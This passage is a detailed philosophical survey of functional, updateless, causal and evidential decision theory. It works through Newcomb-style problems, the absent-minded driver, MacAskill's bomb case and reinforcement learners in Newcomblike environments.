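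This is not what people usually mean when they ask what would happen if someone took both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, advised them in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to stop making claims about such sentences and say plainly that the agent supposes something about FDT's output. Otherwise, he argued, FDT would be a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper conceived it, with an unusual view about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

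Yudkowsky and Soares also use the formula to answer the dominance argument. If we imagine a different act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxing is always better by $1,000. If we instead hold fixed that the forecast nearly always matches the output, one-boxing is better. Each way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance principle, so we can't use dominance to choose between them. This removes an argument for CDT without yet providing one for FDT.

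### Two senses in which a program fixes the forecast

Two different claims are easy to run together here:

- The causal claim is that the physical program, meaning the text in the machine's memory, is a cause of both the forecast and the act.
- The logical claim is that the output of the abstract function fixes both the forecast and the act.

Nobody in the dispute denies the causal claim in cases where the Predictor reads the code. That claim is enough to show that a programmer should submit a one-boxing program, and that a player who faces CliqueBot should submit CliqueBot. Komponisto's argument that nobody collects $1,001,000 assumes only that the causal claim is true and that the Predictor and the machine make no errors.

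The causal claim is not enough to justify one-boxing once the boxes are on the table. The program's text is then a common cause of the act and the forecast, just as the gene in Nozick's example was of the disease and the scholarly career. If a correlation due to a common cause gave Nozick's man no reason to play baseball, it gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000. FDT can treat the two cases differently only by relying on the logical claim.

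A program's text can cause a forecast even if the program's output makes no difference to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the Predictor reads only the comment at the top of the file and fills box B if the comment says "one-boxer". The program's output then doesn't affect the forecast, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, and the programmer should submit a two-boxing program with a comment that falsely says "one-boxer".

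Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an alien program that happens to compute the same function on the same input. Neither program's text affects the other, but FDT recommends cooperating because their outputs must match. FDT here goes beyond the advice to do what the best program to submit would do. By causal reasoning, a programmer should submit a program that defects, since nothing she writes can change what the alien program does.

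An FDT agent imagines a different output, not different source code, because she hasn't yet worked out what her code returns. The code itself already exists when she deliberates, and the Predictor may already have read it. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent who asks how she would do with each of several other decision functions, and then imitates the best. Her actual function, d, carries out this search, and the Predictor forecasts the output of d. To evaluate another function f, she has to imagine that the Predictor forecasts as though d behaved like f, so she has to imagine a different output from d, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

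### A copy and a gene

Suppose the Predictor runs a copy of the agent 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. She is right whenever she runs the copy and half the time when she tosses the coin, so her accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Box B is full with probability 0.9 if the agent's function returns ONE and 0.1 if it returns BOTH.

Another Predictor is also right 90% of the time, whether people take one box or two, but she looks only at whether they have a certain gene. The agent's choice doesn't affect her genes. Let g be her credence that the Predictor has filled box B on the basis of the gene. Under FDT and EDT, the options have these values:

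| | Copy 80% of the time, otherwise a coin | Gene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDT, one-boxing | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | g × $1,000,000 |
| FDT, two-boxing | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 | g × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| EDT, one-boxing | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| EDT, two-boxing | $101,000 | $101,000 |

FDT recommends taking one box from the Predictor with the copy and both boxes from the Predictor who looks at the gene. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, as long as the act is still evidence about the gene. But if the gene works by giving people an urge to take both boxes, an agent who notices the urge learns nothing more about the gene from her act, and EDT, like FDT, then recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

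The gene Predictor's record also has to come from people who don't all follow FDT, because FDT agents would take both boxes whether or not they had the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar problem in the *smoking lesion*, an older case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would no longer be correlated. FDT recommends smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is so confused that philosophers should abandon it.

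"Cheating Death in Damascus" uses a simpler case, in which an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will see taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her, so she takes the $1. Her belief is then true, but only because she acted on it. An agent following CDT or FDT ignores this correlation and takes the $100. Someone who wants to one-box without EDT's mistakes therefore needs a way to decide which non-causal correlations to keep and which to ignore.

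In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor can do well without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the Predictor might only ask where people come from. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory (FDT) then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and so FDT fails to recommend one box in most cases of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

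One commenter replied that two-boxing is correct in these cases, because taking one box doesn't make anyone Scottish. This seems right if we already accept that the correlation with a gene doesn't matter. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who answered MacAskill at length, agreed, however, that FDT seems to two-box more than one would like. He suggested that some of these regularities might depend on people's reasoning after all. If 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, then supposing that one such Scot chose differently might mean supposing that the others did too. He admitted that this connection would be much weaker and might not change the forecast.

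MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. We could gradually make the gene's effect on the box more like a prediction, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch the advice from two boxes to one. Demski and others replied that any theory that picks the best option has such switching points. If the Predictor runs a copy with probability c and otherwise looks at the gene, one-boxing is better by c × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so FDT's advice switches at c = 0.1%, where the two options are worth the same. This answers the objection when the agent is unsure whether the Predictor ran a copy, but not when the process definitely isn't a copy and only somewhat resembles one, because FDT has no rule for converting resemblance into a probability.

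In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supposes that forecasts based on a gene and on a simulation are each 99.9% accurate and are wrong in exactly the same cases. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the two methods always agree, it shouldn't matter which one the Predictor uses. If she uses both, and the first result to arrive determines what goes in the box, then surely the agent shouldn't care which arrives first. But FDT recommends two-boxing if the Predictor used the gene and one-boxing if she used the simulation.

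Some readers of the post denied that FDT gives different advice. If the simulation's result has to match the gene whatever the agent's function returns, then the result doesn't depend on the function, and FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. If the two methods only happen to agree, a different output from the function would make them disagree, and FDT does give different advice.

CDT makes a similar distinction, however. Suppose someone watches which boxes the agent reaches for, instead of predicting it, and fills box B only if she reaches for that box alone. CDT recommends one-boxing, because the act now causes the box to be full. It would still recommend two-boxing if the contents depended on a gene, even if the gene and the watcher had always agreed. A causal theorist therefore can't argue that perfect agreement between two processes makes it irrelevant which one fills the box, and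 has to argue instead that causal dependence matters and subjunctive dependence doesn't.

### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

FDT's advice depends on what computes the agent's function, and MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer and runs a different algorithm. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. The physical process is the same on either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that whether the Predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on an arbitrary choice about how to interpret her symbols.

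A commenter answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate the outputs of one into those of the other. Similarly, if an agent outputs "two-box" while her simulation outputs "deux boîtes", she should compare this pair with "one-box" and "une boîte". We can tell which translation matters from the payoffs, because the Predictor fills box B after some outputs of her simulation and not after others. The agent only needs to know which of her own outputs goes with a full box, not what the symbols mean.

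One of the 2026 replies to Bentham's Bulldog proposed that two processes are related in the way that matters if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. MacAskill's calculators meet this test because anyone who reads one display can get the other by changing the sign. The reply conceded that the test works only for computations hard enough that such a shortcut is useful, but an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her own output. It also gave the example of twins who run on two versions of a programming language that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Each twin can prove that translating a program between the versions never changes its behaviour, and can conclude that if it cooperates, the other will too.

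I think these replies deal with the two calculators. FDT needs the output of one process to fix something about the other, but the two don't have to run the same algorithm. Dai allowed for this when he included an S′ that returns only the first bit of S's output.

MacAskill raises a harder problem. There may be too many ways to translate physical states into steps of a computation. On most accounts, a physical process performs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost anything to almost anything. Part of the US economy might then count as running the agent's algorithm. When she imagined a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy, which is clearly irrelevant to how many boxes she should take. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must avoid this, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding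 one. He added that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what computations a brain performs needs such an account too, so the problem is not unique to FDT.

We could accept only translations that can be written down before the outputs are known. "Change the sign" works for any sum, but we couldn't use a rule that matched ONE to last year's steel prices to predict the next choice. This restriction would exclude the economy, but it would also make subjunctive dependence a matter of what one can infer from what. FDT would then be closer to EDT than Yudkowsky and Soares intended.

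Bentham's Bulldog describes a further puzzle about a twin who is psychologically identical to the agent until the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The twin defects. If the agent also defects, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should have defected. The puzzle assumes that her choice decides whether the algorithms are the same. If both twins are deterministic and receive the same input, their earlier psychology already determines that they will make the same choice, and the agent can infer from the twin's defection that she will defect too. If they can act differently after identical histories, they were never computing the same deterministic function.

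### Supposing that a function returns something else

If `always_one` returns ONE, it does so as a matter of logic, and supposing that it returns BOTH is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. FDT needs suppositions of this kind, called *counterpossibles*, for every option except the one the agent actually takes. Schwarz objects that we have no good model of how to reason from an impossible supposition, and he has three specific worries:

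1. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from a supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT returned BOTH when in fact it returns ONE, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
2. An agent who supposes that FDT returns BOTH presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. Basic arithmetic implies that FDT returns ONE, so her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws.
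3. FDT's output is not an event at one time and place. If FDT returned something else in this problem, it isn't clear whether it would return something else in other problems too.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a Predictor that uses a different program from the agent's. In that case, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the Predictor's function would also have returned something else if the agent's had returned BOTH instead of ONE. The conclusion is that FDT yields no recommendation, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the Predictor runs an exact simulation.

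Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a theory of counterpossibles and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works while the agent doesn't yet know what her function returns. It is less convincing if she can prove what she will do, because considering any other action would then mean supposing something she knows to be false.

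The formula itself avoids Schwarz's first worry. The *do* operator recalculates only the downstream nodes rather than deriving everything that follows from a sentence, and no arrow in the graph leads to a round square. But someone has to decide which arrows to draw, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out the structure of subjunctive dependence as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The remaining objection is that we have no way to tell which graph to use.

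Demski mentions two partial answers. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, partly answers the second worry because it doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. So far it has produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities, which do not always give FDT's verdicts. The other answer is a version of UDT based on the logic of provability, the tool behind FairBot. Its agents are deterministic, but they have a well-defined set of possibilities to consider, which depends on what they can prove. Demski calls this a toy model, and it doesn't show how to draw the graph for an ordinary predictor.

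Schwarz's third worry matters even in simple cases. Suppose the Predictor relies on how the agent chose last year, when the small prize was $1,100 instead of $1,000. If her function's returning BOTH for this year's prize would mean that it had also returned BOTH for last year's, then the forecast depends on her output and she should take one box. Otherwise, she should take both. The formula gives no answer until someone decides whether to draw an arrow between the two outputs.

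### Can the agent suppose something possible instead?

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, or the kind who two-boxes. Both suppositions are possible, and they seem to give FDT's verdicts about both the copy and the gene. If the Predictor examined her before filling the boxes, he would presumably have filled box B for a one-boxer, and her genes could have been the same either way.

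This suggestion doesn't give FDT's verdict about the alien program, because a program with no connection to the agent would do the same thing even if she were a different kind of agent. The suggestion also relies on the causal claim that her earlier disposition affected the forecast, and it makes FDT look much more like Gauthier's theory. Schwarz complains that the paper doesn't discuss *Morals by Agreement*, which he thinks it closely resembles.

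Another way to avoid supposing something impossible is to ask what the agent would expect if she learned that her function returns ONE. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT. Learning that her function returns ONE would also make her more confident that she lacks the gene for two-boxing, so she would take one box from the gene Predictor, a choice FDT is not supposed to recommend.

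One could then revise the theory to count only what she would learn about other algorithms. But suppose an algorithm checks whether she has a lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Learning that her function returns "don't smoke" would be evidence that this algorithm hasn't damaged her health, so under the revised theory she shouldn't smoke. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a relation between algorithms that is more than correlation, and that nobody has said what it is. This is a strong objection to replacing counterpossibles with ordinary conditional probabilities, but it leaves open whether some account of counterpossibles could work.

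### Are causal interventions any better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT also involves imagining impossible things. In their view, holding the forecast fixed while changing the act, as CDT does, requires us to imagine a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz denies this. He says that a causal theorist who considers what would happen if a two-boxer took one box is considering a scenario in which the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, and that nothing about this scenario is impossible.

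Both are partly right. Suppose the Predictor correctly ran the agent's function yesterday and got BOTH. If the agent takes one box today on the same input, her machine has either malfunctioned or begun to compute a different function. Either could happen, so CDT doesn't have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. But the function that outputs one-boxing in Schwarz's scenario can't be the one the Predictor ran. CDT's supposition is possible only because it breaks the link between these two functions, and the dispute is about whether to keep that link.

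Readers of the 2026 post raised further doubts about the causal side. Under Lewis's theory, we consider the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, and one reader asked whether there is a fact about which world is closest. Another noted that Pearl defines causes in terms of interventions, but that it is hard to define an intervention without already referring to causes. These are fair questions for CDT, but they concern how to choose among possible situations. FDT requires a similar choice among impossible ones, where we have less to guide us.

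Demski tried to put the two theories on the same footing by arguing that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing a different mathematical fact. A commenter replied that one can take a mathematical model of a physical system, change its state by hand and calculate what happens next. This breaks the system's laws at one point but is still well defined. Demski then withdrew the argument.

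Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument from a case in which CDT's suppositions, though possible, seem to mislead the agent. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, and has already predicted perfectly where the man will be. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to the man, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. FDT recommends staying, because Death will find him in either city and staying saves the $1,000. Under CDT, if the man expects to stay, he will think he would survive in Aleppo, but once he expects to flee, he will think he would survive in Damascus.

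Suppose someone then offers him, for a dollar, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent turns it down because he evaluates his options as though he already had at least that chance, even though he believes he will certainly die without the coin. This seems to be a real drawback of ignoring the link between prediction and act. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong. Even if it does, the case shows only that CDT's possible suppositions can be bad guides to action, and we still need to know how to reason from FDT's impossible ones.

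This leaves open how an agent could find out which graph is correct. Demski notes Yudkowsky's earlier point that CDT also takes its causal graph as given, and doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see every move matched, and might conclude that it controls both players before discovering that they run on separate computers.

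But the robot would be relying on a correlation, which is also all that connects the gene to the act. An experimenter can often separate causes from mere correlations by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. She can replace the text of the agent's program and watch the forecast change, which shows that the text is a cause of the forecast. She can't make the same function return something different on the same input, so she can't test in the same way whether the function's output causes the forecast.

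## Judging single acts and judging whole policies

In Newcomb's problem the agent cannot see into box B, so her act can be evidence about what is there. If box B is also transparent, she knows what each act will bring before she chooses. Under both EDT and CDT, she should then take both boxes. Leaving the $1,000 is rational only under a theory that evaluates whole policies.

### Transparent boxes

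In this version, the Predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B after seeing that it is full. The agent then looks into both boxes and chooses.

The rule has to specify what the agent sees. Suppose the Predictor simply filled box B for people who will one-box. A program that takes one box when B is full and both when B is empty would make either forecast come true, so the rule wouldn't determine what goes in the box. A program that did the opposite would make either forecast false. With the more careful rule, the Predictor runs the program once, on the input "box B is full", and acts on the output. The payoffs depend only on what the agent would do, so the problem is decision-determined.

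The agent might see either of two things and can respond to each in two ways, which makes four policies. The last two columns give the expected payoff with a perfect Predictor and with one who is right 99% of the time.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Perfect Predictor | 99% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
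| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. With a perfect Predictor, always taking only B does equally well, because an agent who would take only B when it is full never finds it empty.

Now suppose the agent can already see the million. She knows she will get $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one, so CDT recommends taking both. So does EDT, because once she has seen the million, taking both boxes is not evidence that it is missing. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that a good predictor foresees this choice, so followers of CDT and EDT will almost always see an empty box and followers of FDT a full one. FDT can recommend one-boxing here because its formula uses the observation only as an input to the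 decision function and does not condition on it.

### How UDT came to choose a policy

Dai's first version of UDT, described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also never discards the possibilities that an input rules out. An algorithm that receives the input X still counts the programs in which it receives some other input.

Dai's example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. The Predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the agent for $100. On tails she pays the agent $10,000 if she forecasts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent starts with $100. If the forecast is reliable, the two possible responses to heads have these average results:

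Give: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An agent who sees heads and updates on it compares losing nothing with losing $100, and refuses to pay. An agent following UDT pays the $100, even though the coin has already landed and the agent will get nothing in return.

MacAskill objects, roughly, that UDT ignores evidence. Suppose someone's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If she should maximize expected utility by her prior, it seems that she should order avocado. Demski replies in a comment that UDT uses the prior to rank policies, and one policy is to order whichever she turns out to like. By her prior, this policy has higher expected utility than ordering avocado regardless. Dai had already made the point with an urn of five red and five white balls, where an AI states the probability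 that the next ball is red and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The function with the best average score over all possible orders returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, such as 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, which is the same answer that updating gives. Choosing by the prior differs from updating only when what happens in one case depends on what the agent would do in another, as it does when somebody predicts her choices.

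Dai's first rule still chose one output at a time, for the input that had arrived, which can fail when copies of a program need to coordinate. Suppose two copies of one program receive the inputs 1 and 2, each must output LEFT or RIGHT, and their owner gets $10 only if the outputs differ. The best output for input 1 depends on what the program returns on input 2. If the first copy assigns equal probability to both possibilities, LEFT and RIGHT each have an expected value of $5. The other copy makes the same calculation, both break the tie in favour of LEFT, and the owner gets nothing.

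Suppose instead that each copy compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four, and two of them pay $10. Both copies go through the list in the same order, so both stop at "LEFT on 1, RIGHT on 2", and each gives the output listed for its own input. Dai made this change in a February 2010 follow-up, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The change makes no difference for an agent with a single kind of input, as in the original Newcomb's problem.

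A comment under Dai's first post gives much the same rule from the programmer's point of view. The AI should return the output its creator would have listed for the input it receives, if the creator had had time to write a giant table of the best output for every possible input. No real program could search all such tables by brute force, since 20 yes-or-no observations make about a million possible inputs, and with two possible acts for each input there are about 2 to the power of a million tables.

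As Demski puts it in game-theoretic terms, UDT picks the best strategy for the whole game and drops the usual requirement that the strategy also be best from every point onward. In ordinary problems with a single player who forgets nothing, a strategy that is best for the whole game is also best from every point she can reach by following it. If she forgets things, the two requirements can conflict even without a Predictor.

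### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

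If he has to choose a definite act, the best plan is to drive on at every exit and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit while following this plan, he should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

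Letting him choose at random gives a better plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

On the road he also needs α, the probability that he is at the first exit. With p = 2/3, he sees the second exit on two trips out of three and the first on every trip, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, its value seems to be

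0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

and this is highest at p = 1/3. The change appears to raise his expectation from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who made a habit of it would average only 1, which is less than the 4/3 he gave up.

One problem with this calculation is that α depends on p. A driver who passes exits less often is more likely to be at the first. If he keeps revising p and α until they are consistent, he arrives at p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as the only strategy he would never want to revise in this way. Commenters on a post by Dai tried substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula before maximizing, and got about 0.53. They traced the error to double counting, because the average counts a trip past both exits twice, though the trip yields only one payoff.

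| How the driver sets p | p | Average payoff per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans at the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Revises that plan once at an exit | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Revises until p and α agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Maximizes the average over exits visited | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency between the plan and the act. The driver at an exit controls only what he does there. He should hold fixed what he does at the other exit and ask whether a different act here would help. Suppose that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Then:

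Turn off: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Drive on: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result that an agent following the best plan can't do better by changing a single act while treating her other acts as given. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs an exception for agents whose confusion is one-sided, such as a driver who would recognise the first exit on reaching it but can't tell at the second which exit he has reached.

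The agreement also requires the driver to have the right α and to be able to randomize, and planning requires neither. If he gave each possible trip its ordinary probability and divided it equally among the exits on that trip, he would get α = 2/3. Driving on would then be worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, and he would abandon the plan. If he can't randomize, his best plan is to drive on every time, but if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed at driving on, turning off is worth 2 and driving on 1. No definite act passes the test. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute the plan and carry it out, which is in effect what UDT does. Dai concedes in the discussion that UDT makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, and finds this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

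### When the test accepts a worse policy

A policy can pass the act-by-act test without being the best one. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Suppose, for illustration, that going right twice is worth 2, going left twice is worth 1, and a mixture is worth 0. If she plans to go left both times, she will find at either choice that going right would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0. She therefore has no reason to change either act alone, although she should change both, since that would raise her payoff to 2. An agent who could remember her first choice would avoid this problem, because she could go right the first time and then, remembering that, go right again.

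So judging single acts can confirm inferior policies as well as the best one. In the driver's case it confirms only the best, which may be why the case seems to reconcile the two ways of judging. It does less to reconcile them for Newcomb's problem, because the agent's policy there also affects the forecast, while the driver's policy affects his payoff only through what he does at the exits.

There is an exception if the Predictor runs a copy of the agent who can't tell that she is a copy. The causal argument about Howard's slow program then applies to the transparent boxes too. An agent who follows the best policy and sees a full box B has an even chance of being the copy. If she is the copy and takes both boxes, the real agent will face an empty box, take both and collect $1,000. If she is the real agent, taking both yields $1,001,000. Taking both therefore yields $501,000 on average, compared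 with $1,000,000 for taking only box B. So CDT recommends one-boxing, provided she cares about the real agent's money even if she is the copy.

### The bomb

MacAskill gives a case where the agent dies if she follows the best policy. She faces two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the only person left in the universe, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

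Suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb, so that the forecast concerns what the agent does on seeing one. Let D be the loss, in dollars, that she would count as equal to burning to death. The two policies cost, on average:

Take Left on seeing a bomb: D × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right on seeing a bomb: very nearly $100

Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than 100 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁶, dollars. If she values it at a trillion dollars, the expected cost of the risk is a trillionth of a dollar. Under FDT and UDT, she should therefore take Left, and she burns in the situation MacAskill describes.

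MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields most. Theories of expected utility exist to handle uncertainty, and this agent faces none. She has a happy life ahead of her and can keep it by paying $100. Taking Left will not change the dead predictor's forecast or protect a reputation, since no one else remains to learn of it. The Left policy is better only in cases where the box has no bomb, and she can see that hers has one. Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation of Left worse than anything its rivals recommend in their own most awkward cases. He adds that the principle doesn't require literal certainty, because a version for near-certainty would also rule out Left.

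Demski replies that the objection considers only the rare case in which taking Left turns out badly. An agent who would take Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one in favor of living and paying nothing. If 10²⁴ such agents faced the predictor, about one would burn, and together they would save 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares the objection that the agent now knows the outcome to a gambler calling an excellent bet irrational after seeing the dice. Anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to be in it, and MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate. If he had mentioned only a bomb and a $100 fee, FDT would recommend Right too. With a perfect predictor, an agent who takes Left would never face a bomb.

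Unlike the gambler, whose stake is gone, she can still walk away. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost and is asked to pay when no one can make him. Most people think he should pay, but largely because he owes the money to someone, and she owes the dead predictor nothing. Without that comparison, the reply rests on the claim that the odds before the forecast should still govern the act after it. MacAskill denies this claim, and the calculation involving 10²⁶ dollars cannot settle the matter because he can accept it. He would say that it was worth becoming a person who takes Left, just as Parfit said about becoming a threat-ignorer.

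Judging her policy also requires choosing which of her beliefs to start from. If she sets aside having seen the bomb but keeps what she knows about the predictor, Left is the better policy. If she also sets aside her reasons for expecting this predictor rather than one who plants bombs for people disposed to take Left, the advantage may disappear. UDT evaluates policies by a prior but doesn't specify where that prior comes from.

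Another commenter on MacAskill's note thought the case is horrifying partly because it leaves open what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the forecast concerned what she does when Left is safe. The best policy is then to take Left if it is safe and Right if it isn't, and UDT agrees that she should pay the $100. If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell from seeing one whether she is the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, nothing she does will matter to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT cannot reproduce this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a real limitation for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for an AI designed without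 them. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but saw no way to fault her for choosing Right if she hadn't done so.

The predictor could also have read the agent's code without running it. The agent would then know that she was real, and the policy and the act would conflict as sharply as MacAskill intended.

### Learning one act at a time

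A machine that learns from rewards does not need to be programmed with a decision theory, so one might hope to see whether it comes to judge single acts or whole policies. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that estimate the value of each act, update the estimates with every reward, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In these environments the reward depends on both the act and the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the learner chooses each act.

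They illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car is randomly assigned to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which day it is. Careful driving may well do better in this trial. But once everyone knows these cars are always careful, people start to cut them off, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, let r be the probability that the learner takes one box. The Predictor knows r but not how the learner's random draw will turn out, and she fills the box with probability r. One-boxing then yields 10r on average and two-boxing 10r + 5. The policy as a whole yields

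r × 10r + (1 − r) × (10r + 5) = 5 + 5r,

so the best policy is to one-box every time, for 10. But at any given r, the learner's experience is that two-boxing pays 5 more. As it shifts towards two-boxing, both acts become less rewarding and the gap between them stays the same. If it settles on always taking both boxes, it gets 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, keeps trying every act, and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be *strongly ratifiable*. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it ever chooses is the best one available, given that policy. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in their Newcomb's problem, so a learner of this kind cannot settle on one-boxing. Some philosophers hold a similar view, that a decision is rational only if the act it selects looks best given that one has made that decision.

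If rewards vary continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three acts in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. Near that policy, the rewards lead the learner away from it, and the learner's policy almost surely never settles. In other problems, the learner can settle on any of several policies. In one game, two players who follow the same policy get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both strongly ratifiable, though *b* yields half as much. This game has the same structure as the forgetful agent's problem, with a second player in place of the second choice.

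A learner that stops exploring need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the acts it still chooses are equally good given its policy. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner that stopped trying two boxes early enough could keep taking one. The condition can still rule out the best policy. In another of their examples, the best policy mixes two acts almost evenly although one of them always yields slightly more, so a learner that has stopped exploring cannot settle on it.

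In these theorems, experience favours two-boxing only when the Predictor fails to foresee the learner's experimental acts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the Predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way that she fails to foresee. If she were 99% accurate, the learner would find that one-boxing earns far more on average, and it would learn to take one box. When its experimental acts do surprise her, the learner holds the policy fixed and compares acts, as CDT does, so its preference for two boxes is not independent evidence that CDT is right. For someone who builds the learner, the theorems are a warning that rewarding each act need not lead to the policy that earns the most reward.

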